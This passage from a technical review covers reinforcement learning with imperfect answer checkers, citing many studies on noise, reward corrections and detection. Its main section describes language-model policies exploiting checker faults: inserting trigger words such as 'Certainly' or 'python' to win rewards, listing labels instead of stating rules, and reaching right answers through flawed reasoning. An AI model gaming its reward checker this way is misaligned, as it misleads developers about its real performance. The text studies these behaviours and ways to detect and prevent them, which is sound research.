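According to this model, training with a checker whose J is small but positive reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect one, but takes longer. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate" and estimate that training takes about twice as long when J is 0.5. The estimate is rough because $\sigma$ changes too. In their experiments, the policy's starting accuracy was 12.8%. On a problem it solves that often, a checker with a J of 0.5 reduces the learning speed to 68% of what a perfect checker would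 give if all the errors are false negatives, and to 34% if they are all false positives.

A KL penalty changes this prediction. The reward pushes $p$ up, the penalty pulls it back toward its value in the starting model, and $p$ settles where the two balance. A smaller J weakens only the push, so $p$ settles closer to its starting value. Suppose that with a perfect checker and a given penalty, $p$ rises from 25% and settles at 80%. If the checker instead flips 30% of its verdicts at random, J is 0.4, and Rad and colleagues' equation gives a final $p$ of about 53%, which longer training won't raise. The penalty also keeps $p$ from falling to zero when J is negative.

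### Testing the prediction on code

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. They used unit tests as the true verdicts and flipped them independently for each rollout. Training lasted 1,410 steps, with eight rollouts per group and no KL penalty. They ran each setting five times and measured accuracy on 594 other problems.

The fourth column below is the expected gap in advantage between correct and wrong rollouts, calculated for groups of eight on a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time.

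| J | FPR | FNR | Expected gap | Accuracy after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 2.26 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 1.38 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 0.75 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 0.60 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | −0.19 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

For J of zero or more, the results fit the theory well. Accuracy hardly changed when J was zero, and the gains were roughly proportional to the expected gap. With a J of 0.7, the policy was still 2.2 points behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell where the curves would have ended, so the runs don't show that noise leaves the final result unchanged.

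The last row fits poorly. A gap of −0.19 is about a third the size of the gap that raised accuracy by 1.8 points, so accuracy should have fallen by less than a point. Instead, the policy lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suspect that it began writing solutions longer than the token limit. Their software gave those solutions zero reward, which added false negatives and lowered J further. That may explain part of the collapse, but the equation alone doesn't predict how fast a policy deteriorates once J is negative.

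In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their result on late training, when $p$ is close to 1. But that result suggests the opposite, because in it the remaining errors disappear faster when the checker has no false negatives.

The low starting accuracy is a better explanation. With a 70% false-positive rate, about 74% of rollouts earn a reward, and only 17% of those are correct. With a 70% false-negative rate, every rewarded rollout is correct. In very large groups, this would make the gap more than twice as wide with false negatives as with false positives. In groups of eight, the difference between the two cases is smaller because, with false negatives, 73% of groups contain no rewarded rollout and produce no update.

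If this explanation is right, the order should reverse on problems the policy usually solves. Gupta and Joshi note that some researchers recommend putting precision first, while others recommend maximizing J. The formula suggests that precision matters more when most rollouts are wrong and recall matters more once most are correct.

### Why some studies find noise harmless and others don't

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025) in which the checker reversed its verdicts on 40% of the questions, so J was only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. When the checker reversed its verdicts on half of the questions, which makes J zero, the model didn't learn.

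The rise from 4.8% overstates how much mathematics the model learned from the noisy reward. The same untrained model averaged 41.0% on Huang and colleagues' six tests, so its low score on MATH-500 probably means it wasn't yet giving its answers in the expected form. The comparison with noise-free training, which gave a score 3.8 points higher, is more informative.

Plesner and colleagues (2026) also found small drops in performance in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, which trained mainly on programming problems. With Qwen3 8B, reversing the rewards of up to 20% of the groups lowered the validation score by less than one point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. The validation set had only 90 problems, so each problem is worth 1.1 points, and they note that the confidence intervals allow for larger drops. According to Gupta and Joshi, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual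 rollouts in the same study lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

Reversing 10% of groups and reversing 10% of individual rollouts both give a J of 0.8, but they affect GRPO differently. If the checker reverses every verdict in the coin group, the advantages keep their size and change sign, so the correct rollouts get −1.73 and the wrong ones +0.58. If 10% of groups are reversed, the other 90% still update the model in the right direction, and 80% of the signal remains. A group in which every rollout is wrong stays unanimous after the reversal and still produces no update. If the checker instead reverses individual verdicts, a group of eight wrong rollouts has a 57% chance of containing at least one accepted answer, and training then reinforces a wrong solution. These false updates favor no particular solution, so they average out over many groups, but they make each training step noisier.

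Neither kind of reversal closely resembles a rule-based checker's errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement of such errors that found a correlation of 0.53 among eight rollouts for the same problem (0 would mean independent errors), although problem difficulty may explain part of that. A rule that can't parse a problem's answer tends to fail on the whole group of rollouts, but this only removes the learning signal, whereas Plesner and colleagues' reversals also reward wrong answers.

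Plesner and colleagues also trained with real verifier models. With one of them, the best validation reward was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. Gupta and Joshi identify that verifier as a 30-billion-parameter model and report that training with a 4-billion-parameter one reached 0.704. So training that tolerates random reversals can still do much worse with some imperfect verifiers.

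The effect of checker errors also depends on the model being trained. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the checker reversed its verdicts on 30% of the questions, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The theory doesn't explain why models differ in this way. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and the tolerance for errors found with Qwen models may not be typical.

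The largest losses appear in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri and colleagues, 2025). Gupta and Joshi report that randomly reversing individual verdicts in that study lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Training ran for a fixed number of passes through the data, so a policy that learned more slowly had no time to catch up. Training also included a KL penalty, which lowers the level at which the policy's performance settles.

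The training rule also had no clipping to limit the size of each update. When El Mansouri and colleagues restored clipping in a short test, the score with noise rose by about six points. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping barely matters when updates are small, so the updates in these runs were probably large. Without a limit, one wrong verdict can change the policy a lot, and the next group comes from the changed policy.

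### Correcting rewards for known error rates

If J were known, a training program could try to undo the errors. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. The first, which they call backward correction, replaces each reward with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. A correct answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0. These averages match those of a perfect checker, although any single reward may still be wrong.

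This method needs both error rates, and it amplifies noise when J is small because the two possible rewards lie 1/J apart. With a J of 0.1, each wrong verdict shifts a reward by 10. When Cai and colleagues deliberately gave the method wrong error rates, it did well if the rates were too low and worse if they were too high.

Their second method, forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies each rollout's update by a weight that depends on the verdict:

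$$w = \begin{cases} \text{FNR} & \text{if accepted} \\ \text{FNR} - 1 & \text{if rejected} \end{cases}$$

With an FNR of 20%, accepted answers get a weight of +0.2 and rejected answers get −0.8. The checker accepts a correct answer 80% of the time, so a correct answer's average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. A wrong answer's average weight is −J, here −0.7. On average, training therefore lowers the probability of wrong solutions without directly changing that of correct ones. Since the probabilities of all solutions add up to 1, the correct ones become more likely. The false-positive rate changes only how strongly training lowers the probability of wrong solutions on average.

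Neither correction works with ordinary GRPO. Both replace the two possible rewards with two other numbers, but GRPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which yields the same advantages as the original rewards. In the coin group, accepted rollouts get an advantage of +1.73 with or without correction. Cai and colleagues therefore skip dividing by the standard deviation in both methods and, for forward correction, also skip subtracting the mean.

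El Mansouri and colleagues ran into the same problem. Their correction is exact for Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. For ordinary GRPO, it would be exact only if the standard deviation of the true rewards were known. They estimate it from the noisy rewards and set a minimum for the estimated variance, which could otherwise be negative.

### Estimating the false-negative rate during training

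Cai and colleagues estimate the FNR as training proceeds. A small language-model verifier rechecks a random 10% of the rollouts that the rules rejected. If it accepts $L$ of them, the estimated number of false negatives is $L/0.1$. With $P$ rollouts accepted by the rules, and assuming that all of those are correct,

$$\widehat{\text{FNR}} = \frac{L/0.1}{L/0.1 + P}$$

The program averages this over recent steps, giving the newest estimate a weight of 10%.

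The estimate counts every wrong answer that the verifier accepts as a false negative of the rules. The MATH-500 counts show how much this can inflate the estimate. The rules accepted no wrong answers there, so they had rejected all 168 wrong answers that the verifier accepted. If 260 answers were correct, the rules accepted 208. Rechecking every rejection with that verifier would give an FNR of at least 168/376, or 45%, although the true rate was 20%.

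### What the corrections gain

The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests after training on DeepScaleR. "Rechecking" means that the verifier's verdict replaces the rules' verdict on the sampled rejections. The last column adds forward correction with the estimated FNR.

| Model | Untrained | Rules only | Rechecking | Rechecking and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
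| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points above rules alone on all four models, but rechecking alone scored up to 1.8 points below rules alone on three of them. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Cai and colleagues report that the verifier rechecked 8.1% of rollouts and overturned 23% of those verdicts, so rechecking changed fewer than 2% of the rewards. If such a small change can accompany a loss of 1.5 points, a gain of about two points isn't strong evidence that the correction helps.

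The theory doesn't explain the gain either. If errors are random, the uncorrected reward already pushes the policy in the right direction on average, with J times the strength. Forward correction subtracts a constant from that reward, which doesn't change the average direction. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and say that the constant matters in practice because of finite batches, clipping and the KL penalty.

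The correction also changes GRPO in ways that have little to do with error rates. For example, when the rules reject every rollout in a group, GRPO normally makes no update, but with the correction and an FNR of 20%, each rollout gets −0.8. Cai and colleagues varied the assumed FNR between 10% and 30%, with a true value of 20%, and the scores hardly changed. So the gain may come from dropping GRPO's normalization, and an accurate estimate of the error rate may contribute little.

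The gains were much larger with artificial noise. In one test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Without correction, the average score fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. With backward correction it rose to 31.2%, and with forward correction to 31.9%. J was positive for both kinds of format (0.75 and 0.35), so Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that the uncorrected run would improve too.

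Another uncorrected run, on Llama-3.2-3B, also did much worse than expected from J. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, and both corrections prevented the loss. These uncorrected runs seem to have been unstable for some reason other than the direction of the average update. The corrections evidently helped with the instability, but a developer whose uncorrected training is stable should expect gains closer to those in the table.

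According to Gupta and Joshi, El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics when they corrected for the errors of real reward models. They estimated the error rates in advance from labeled examples, in which the wrong solutions were artificially altered ones. On those examples, AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. But when Tao and colleagues tested it on real answers to hard-to-check problems, it accepted between 18% and 46% of the wrong ones. Error rates measured on artificial mistakes may therefore be far from the rates during training.

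Both of Cai and colleagues' corrections use one pair of error rates for all answers, so they can't remove an error that favors particular answers. If the checker accepts wrong solutions that open with a certain phrase, those solutions still get more reward than other wrong ones after correction. Wrong reference answers cause the same problem, and forward correction failed in Zhu and Kang's experiment even with the true error rate. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

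## Errors that the model learns to exploit

A checker's error is systematic if it depends on a feature of the problem or the output, such as a word, a format or the size of the answer. The policy can then make the error more or less common by changing how often it produces that feature. The rate of a systematic error can therefore rise from near 0% to near 100% during training, while the rates of random errors stay fixed.

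### How a rare false positive grows

Suppose a faulty checker accepts every solution that contains the word "Certainly", and the word appears in 5% of the policy's rollouts, at the same rate in correct and incorrect ones. The false-positive rate then starts at 5%, and a group of eight rollouts has a 34% chance of including the word at least once.

If one of the six wrong rollouts on the coin problem contains "Certainly", the checker accepts it along with the two correct ones, and all three get +1.29. Every wrong solution rewarded this way contains "Certainly", so each one makes the word more likely. If the errors were random, the wrong solutions the checker rewarded would have nothing in common, and their effects would mostly cancel out.

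The next batch therefore contains the word more often. On a problem that the policy solves 25% of the time, including the word raises the average reward from 0.25 to 1. The false-positive rate rises as the word spreads. Once every rollout contains the word, every reward is 1 and the policy stops learning.

If the policy learns the mathematics first, the word adds little to the expected reward, only 0.05 at a success rate of 95%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes the feedback in general terms. As wrong answers make up a larger share of accepted answers, they contribute more to the update, which favors further growth in their share. But growth isn't guaranteed, because the changes that make correct answers more likely can also make the accepted errors less likely.

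### Planting errors in an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in an otherwise exact checker. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the true answer, so the researchers knew the correct verdict on every rollout.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B were trained for 500 steps with DAPO's variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems, with four rollouts per problem. The table shows pass@1 on 500 other problems after training with different faults.

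| The checker's fault | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects solutions that use a certain LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
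| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, the oracle reward rises more slowly but ends near the ideal level. In a plateau, it settles at a lower level, and in a collapse it eventually falls. The term "delay" fits OLMo's result only loosely, since its 80.0% is 13.5 points below the ideal run, but that policy might have caught up with more training.

When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy started its solution with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. When the trigger was "python", it wrote computer code and made up the output because it couldn't run the code. For the sum above, the made-up output led to an answer of −33.054, but the correct answer is 79.637.

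Qwen kept most of its ability at the plateau. After training with "Certainly", it still solved 90.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after ideal training and 4.0% after training with "python". The untrained model scored 20.6% at the sampling temperature used in training, but 53.3% at a lower temperature, which makes its choices less random. Much of the rise from 20.6% to the plateau's 64.3% may therefore reflect more consistent output rather than better arithmetic.

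The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes well. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted answers, so the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policy ended up worse, especially with OLMo. A one-sided range probably trains the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

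Real tolerances are far smaller than 10%, but they can still matter. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct already gave many nearly correct answers before the researchers trained it. It plateaued when they used a tolerance of 0.0001, the same as math_equal's, and collapsed with every larger tolerance they tried. Sums of long decimals are the worst case for this fault, because a small slip leaves the answer close to the right one.

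### Which triggers cause a collapse

To explain why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They compute each rollout's advantage from the true verdicts, $A^*_i$, and average it over the set $S_t$ of rollouts that contain the trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

On the coin problem, the true advantages are +1.73 for the two correct rollouts and −0.58 for the six wrong ones. If a word appears in both correct rollouts and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58)/3, or 0.96. If it appears only in wrong rollouts, its conditional advantage is −0.58. If it appears in one correct rollout and three wrong ones, its conditional advantage is zero, because a quarter of those rollouts are correct, the same fraction as in the whole group.

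The researchers then sampled 10,240 solutions from an untrained model and looked for three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They trained about 60 copies of OLMo, each with a different phrase as the trigger. The table shows four of these runs.

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Used the phrase in correct working |
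| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Used the phrase in correct working |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeated the prompt and never answered |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Dropped the phrase and solved the problems |

The other runs mostly followed the same pattern. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread and caused a plateau, even when they were fairly rare at first. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were initially common and faded if they were rare. The last two triggers in the table have almost the same conditional advantage, so their outcomes probably differed because of their initial frequency.

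Egashira and colleagues say that the rare phrases faded because the true reward didn't support them. That can't be the whole reason, since the faulty checker rewarded every output that contained them. Another part of the explanation is that a trigger phrase adds little to the reward once the policy has learned to solve most of the problems, so a rare phrase has to spread before then.

Tests with an unreliable trigger fit this explanation. When the checker accepted only 50% of outputs containing "python", the policy didn't exploit the fault and learned almost normally. If code outputs are nearly always wrong, their average reward is about 0.5, so ordinary solutions earn more once over half of them are right. When the checker accepted 80% of outputs containing "python", they kept their advantage for longer. Learning was much slower, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first and recovered only after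 about step 100.

The policy also has to produce the text that triggers the fault. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect on it. A checker that is safe with one model may therefore fail with another.

Conditional advantage is easier to use as an explanation than as a prediction, because a developer can compute it before training only if they already know the trigger and have correct verdicts on a sample of solutions.

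### Why false negatives mostly delay learning

A systematic false negative, in which the checker consistently rejects correct answers written in a certain form, never rewards a wrong answer. The policy can earn a reward only by giving a correct answer in a form the checker accepts, so it learns to avoid the rejected form. After that, the checker judges its answers accurately.

Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case by rejecting every solution that a language detector classified as English. The false-negative rate started near 100% but dropped quickly. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated English words that made the detector misclassify its text. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual and with these unwanted habits.

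Avoidable false negatives can still harm training. When the checker rejected solutions without the LaTeX bracket, OLMo finished at 84.6%, almost nine points below the ideal run. The policy also can't avoid every false negative, as the stopped-clock reference showed. If the checker rejects every correct answer in some area of mathematics, the policy gets no signal there.

### Errors that nobody planted

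The language-model verifiers that policies exploited with symbols and empty outputs behaved much like the checker with the "python" trigger. Rule-based checkers can fail this way too. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which the policy had to infer a general rule from labeled examples. The checker tested only whether the labels were correct, so the policy listed the labels instead of stating a rule. From about step 250, the training reward and the true reward diverged.

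Other natural errors do much less damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied programming, where the checker runs the policy's code against a set of tests. A leaky set accepts some wrong programs because it has too few tests. Zhang preregistered the main analysis before collecting the data.

The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 400 steps on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, as the reward. Another five used a stricter set of about 105 tests per task, with all other settings the same.

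Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the leaky tests. On 292 other tasks, all graded with the stricter tests, the policies trained on leaky tests scored only 0.20 points lower. The one-sided 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. About 15% of rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, and this share did not grow. It also didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other models, although for one of them a modest rise could have gone undetected.

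However, both groups of policies gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on a second test, so the leaky tests could have erased most of the gain without exceeding the 1.5-point margin. The stricter tests were also imperfect. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. The rest failed mainly for other reasons, such as faulty tests or time limits.

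The policies seem to have kept making their existing mistakes instead of learning to exploit the tests. For 9 of 11 persistent errors, the same wrong output was at least as common among the programs that the leaky tests accepted from untrained models as among those they accepted from trained ones. This also made the errors predictable before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured how many failed the stricter ones. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of wrongly rewarded programs during training. Gupta and Joshi say that repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of these false positives.

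Parts of this should carry over to answer matching. A loose tolerance also accepts particular wrong answers on particular problems, and a developer can look for them by sampling from the untrained policy and grading the samples with a more careful checker. The lack of harm may not carry over to wrong reference answers, because they make the checker reject the correct answer, while a leaky test set still rewards correct programs. This may be why wrong references lowered accuracy in Zhu and Kang's experiment. The result is also weak evidence about language-model verifiers, which may accept the same meaningless answer on every problem, and about models much larger than Zhang's.

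Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, propose that studies disagree because of this last difference, between an error confined to one problem and an error that works on every problem. They trained a tiny network, with about 100,000 parameters, to multiply single digits. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of errors the same.

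Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, this share fell to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4% when each accepted wrong answer belonged to a single problem. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, accuracy was 84.0% and the share of accepted answers that were wrong averaged 16.0%, ranging from 2% to 56% across ten runs. At a higher learning rate, this share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average.

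All problems update the same network, so training on one affects the answers to the others. If the checker rejects a wrong answer on 63 problems and accepts it on one, training on the 63 makes that answer less likely on the one. When the checker accepts it on all 64, training on each problem makes it more likely on the rest. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own parameters. In Egashira and colleagues' task, "python" earned a reward on every problem, while each correct sum earned one only on its own problem, which may be how "python" displaced correct answers. The network trained on the 64 problems is far too small to establish whether the same happens in language models, but the study suggests which errors to repair first. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart, and Li and colleagues recommend targeting mistakes that the model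 repeats across problems.

### Testing the checker before training

Developers can look for exploitable errors by fuzzing, or running a program on many deliberately awkward inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this to checkers for mathematics, code and tool calls. The method takes a problem with a known answer and generates outputs already labeled right or wrong, such as one that states two contradictory answers. It then runs a permissive and a strict checker on the same outputs. Any output that only the permissive checker accepts is a possible exploit.

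The permissive mathematics checker accepted a solution if the first number in it was correct. It accepted 83.2% of the wrong outputs, while the strict checker accepted none. Ray then added the strict checker's rules one at a time. Before any were added, the checker accepted 100 of 120 wrong outputs. Requiring a marked final answer reduced the number accepted to 28, checking for contradictory answers did not change it, and tightening the numerical tolerance reduced it to zero.

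To test how easily a learner could find the faults, Ray used a simple program that chose among fixed answer templates and received only the reward as feedback. With the permissive mathematics checker, it reached an average reward of 0.97, although only 17% of its answers were correct. With the strict checker, the average reward and the share of correct answers were both about 0.91. Random search found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 trials and within four tries in all 100.

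These results show that the method finds planted faults, though the strict checker's perfect score partly reflects that Ray designed it for the same kinds of error. The evidence from an existing checker is weaker. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 outputs labeled wrong, but all 10 contained the correct value in ordinary text instead of in a marked final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on how strictly the task requires a marked answer. Xin similarly tested real checkers by altering the reference answers, which exposed the tolerance fault in one of the four.

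Ray didn't train a language model, so his experiments can't show which faults a policy would exploit. Fuzzing also misses any trigger that the developer doesn't think to generate, and few people would have tried the word "python" in an arithmetic problem. When fuzzing finds triggers, a developer can estimate each one's frequency and conditional advantage from the untrained policy's solutions and fix the most dangerous ones first.

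### Checking samples during training

The training record alone can't show whether accepted answers are correct. Moya and colleagues prove that if a checker accepts some wrong answers, the record of outputs, verdicts and updates is the same as it would be if those answers were correct, so more data from the same checker doesn't help. A developer may get suspicious when every output becomes the same phrase, but only because they already know what an answer should look like.

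The developer therefore needs an oracle, a much more reliable checker such as a person or a stronger model, to regrade some of the accepted answers. If a share $q$ of accepted answers is wrong, a random sample of $n$ misses all of them with probability

$$(1 - q)^n.$$

The oracle needs to check 59 answers to have a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong answer if 5% are wrong, and 299 if 1% are wrong.

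In the earlier example, the policy was right 25% of the time and used "Certainly" in 5% of its rollouts. The checker accepted all the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones, or 28.75% of rollouts. About 13% of the accepted answers were wrong, so a random sample of 60 accepted answers would contain about eight errors. If only 1% of rollouts contained "Certainly", about 3% of accepted answers would be wrong, and a sample of 60 would have an 83% chance of including at least one error. Finding false negatives requires a separate sample of rejected answers.

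The timing of checks matters as much as the sample size. With the 10% tolerance, Egashira and colleagues' false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, so checks every 100 steps would have come too late. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. This makes studies easier to compare, but the final measurement comes too late to stop exploitation during training. In a run the size of Egashira and colleagues', checking 60 answers every 10 steps would require oracle verdicts on 3,000 of the 128,000 rollouts, or about 2%.

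The oracle also makes mistakes. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers, there is a 70% chance of at least one false alarm in a sample of 60 correct answers. Someone should read the disputed answers before stopping a run. A phrase or format shared among them is better evidence of exploitation than how many there are.

Where an exact checker exists, researchers can score every rollout with it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) did this while training a 4-billion-parameter policy against deliberately degraded checkers, on a task about following written rules. This shows the gap between the training reward and the exact checker's reward at every step, but a developer who could run an exact checker this often would normally train on it directly.

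### Training on some oracle verdicts

Oracle verdicts can also change the training. Moya and colleagues use the verdicts on a sample of accepted answers to adjust each update, making wrong answers that the checker accepted less likely and correct answers more likely. In their experiments, which included one language model, this reduced accepted errors and raised accuracy. The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the reward that the faulty checker gives those errors.

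Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler method, replacing the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. When they used the exact checker once every 10 steps, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. With "python" as the trigger, this schedule only slightly slowed the collapse, and preventing it took the exact checker every second step. In a 500-step run, the two schedules need 12,800 and 64,000 verdicts from the exact checker, compared with 3,000 for the sampling plan above, which can only warn of a problem.

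Alternating between the faulty and exact checkers usually didn't remove the trigger. The policy learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, and the faulty checker's false-positive rate still rose to 100%. The faulty checker then accepted every rollout, so the policy learned only from steps that used the exact checker. If a developer switches every 10 steps, the policy may learn from only about 50 of 500 training steps.

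## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A checker that reads only the final answer gives the same reward to a full derivation, a lucky guess and a calculation in which two mistakes cancel. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, which leaves the correct value, 1/4. Another solution might test n = 1, 2 and 3, then claim the pattern for every n without a proof. If the pattern holds, the answer matches the reference, and GRPO gives this solution the same advantage as a rigorous one (*PAPO*, 2026).

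### How often a guess earns the reward

If a blind guess is right with probability $g$, at least one of 16 independent guesses is right with probability $1 - (1-g)^{16}$. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical policy that reaches the answer by valid reasoning in 5% of its solutions and guesses in the rest.

| Question | One guess is right | At least one of 16 is right | Rewarded solutions that are guesses |
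|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 50% | 99.998% | 90% |
| Four options | 25% | 99.0% | 83% |
| AIME (an integer from 0 to 999) | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Guesses would earn most of the reward on hard true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, so Albalak and colleagues reasonably dropped such questions from Big-Math. Blind guessing would earn almost no reward on AIME problems.

Models can guess answers better than chance. Mang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct one for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test set. One of the four sets was AIME 2024, where answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the correct one only 6.4% of the time. The model may have remembered some answers from earlier training or used clues in the question to narrow the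 range.

### Measuring flawed solutions

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions step by step. A solution with the right answer counted as flawed if it skipped essential steps or contained a logical, conceptual or calculation error, though annotators could ignore small errors that didn't affect the answer. The researchers sampled up to 256 solutions per problem from Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models and used a reward model to choose among them.

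Extra attempts raised accuracy by both measures, but the gap between the automatic score and the human one remained. Flawed solutions made up a larger share of accepted solutions on harder tests. They were also more common with the general Llama models than with the mathematical models, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse on AIME than the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math.

The effect of difficulty is partly arithmetic, because flawed solutions make up a larger share of accepted ones when correct reasoning is rarer. Suppose 2% of flawed attempts reach the right answer. If a model reasons correctly on 80% of its attempts, about 0.5% of accepted solutions are flawed, and this share rises to about 28% if it reasons correctly on only 5%. Wang and colleagues didn't test models trained for long reasoning, so their results may not describe current ones.

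Mang and colleagues studied a version of Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Four annotators classified the flaws in its solutions to problems from four tests.

| Flaw | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked conditions | 34 | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 |
| Pattern without proof | 21 | Testing three cases and claiming all |
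| "Miracle step" | 21 | The correct value appears after confused working |
| Unproved assumption | 18 | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral |
| Error that doesn't matter | 15 | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| |

These flaws differ in seriousness. A missing check that x isn't zero takes one line to repair, but a miracle step has no valid argument behind it to correct. Wang and colleagues' annotators would probably have let some of the last category pass, so the rate of solutions judged flawed depends on how strict the readers are.

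To see whether stronger models make the same mistakes, Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the small model had used flawed reasoning every time it reached the correct answer. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, four (14%) with flawed reasoning. o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, answered 25 correctly, 12 (48%) with flawed reasoning. These rates are higher than they would be on an ordinary test because of how the problems were chosen, but they show that stronger models also reach right answers by flawed reasoning.

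### Who can judge reasoning

People can't read the millions of solutions in a training run, so most studies use a language model as the judge. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o was poor at finding flawed solutions. Mang and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro, which agreed with their annotators much better, with an F1 score of 0.90. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and 1 is perfect.)

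*RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports less favorable results for model judges. Experts marked human solutions against a scoring scheme, and newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, marked the same solutions. No model matched the experts' mark in more than 38% of cases, whereas a second human marker matched it in 82%. Matching an exact mark is harder than deciding whether a solution is valid, and the models may find human solutions harder to judge than model-written ones. Still, the agreement between human markers shows that the scoring scheme was clear enough for people to apply consistently.

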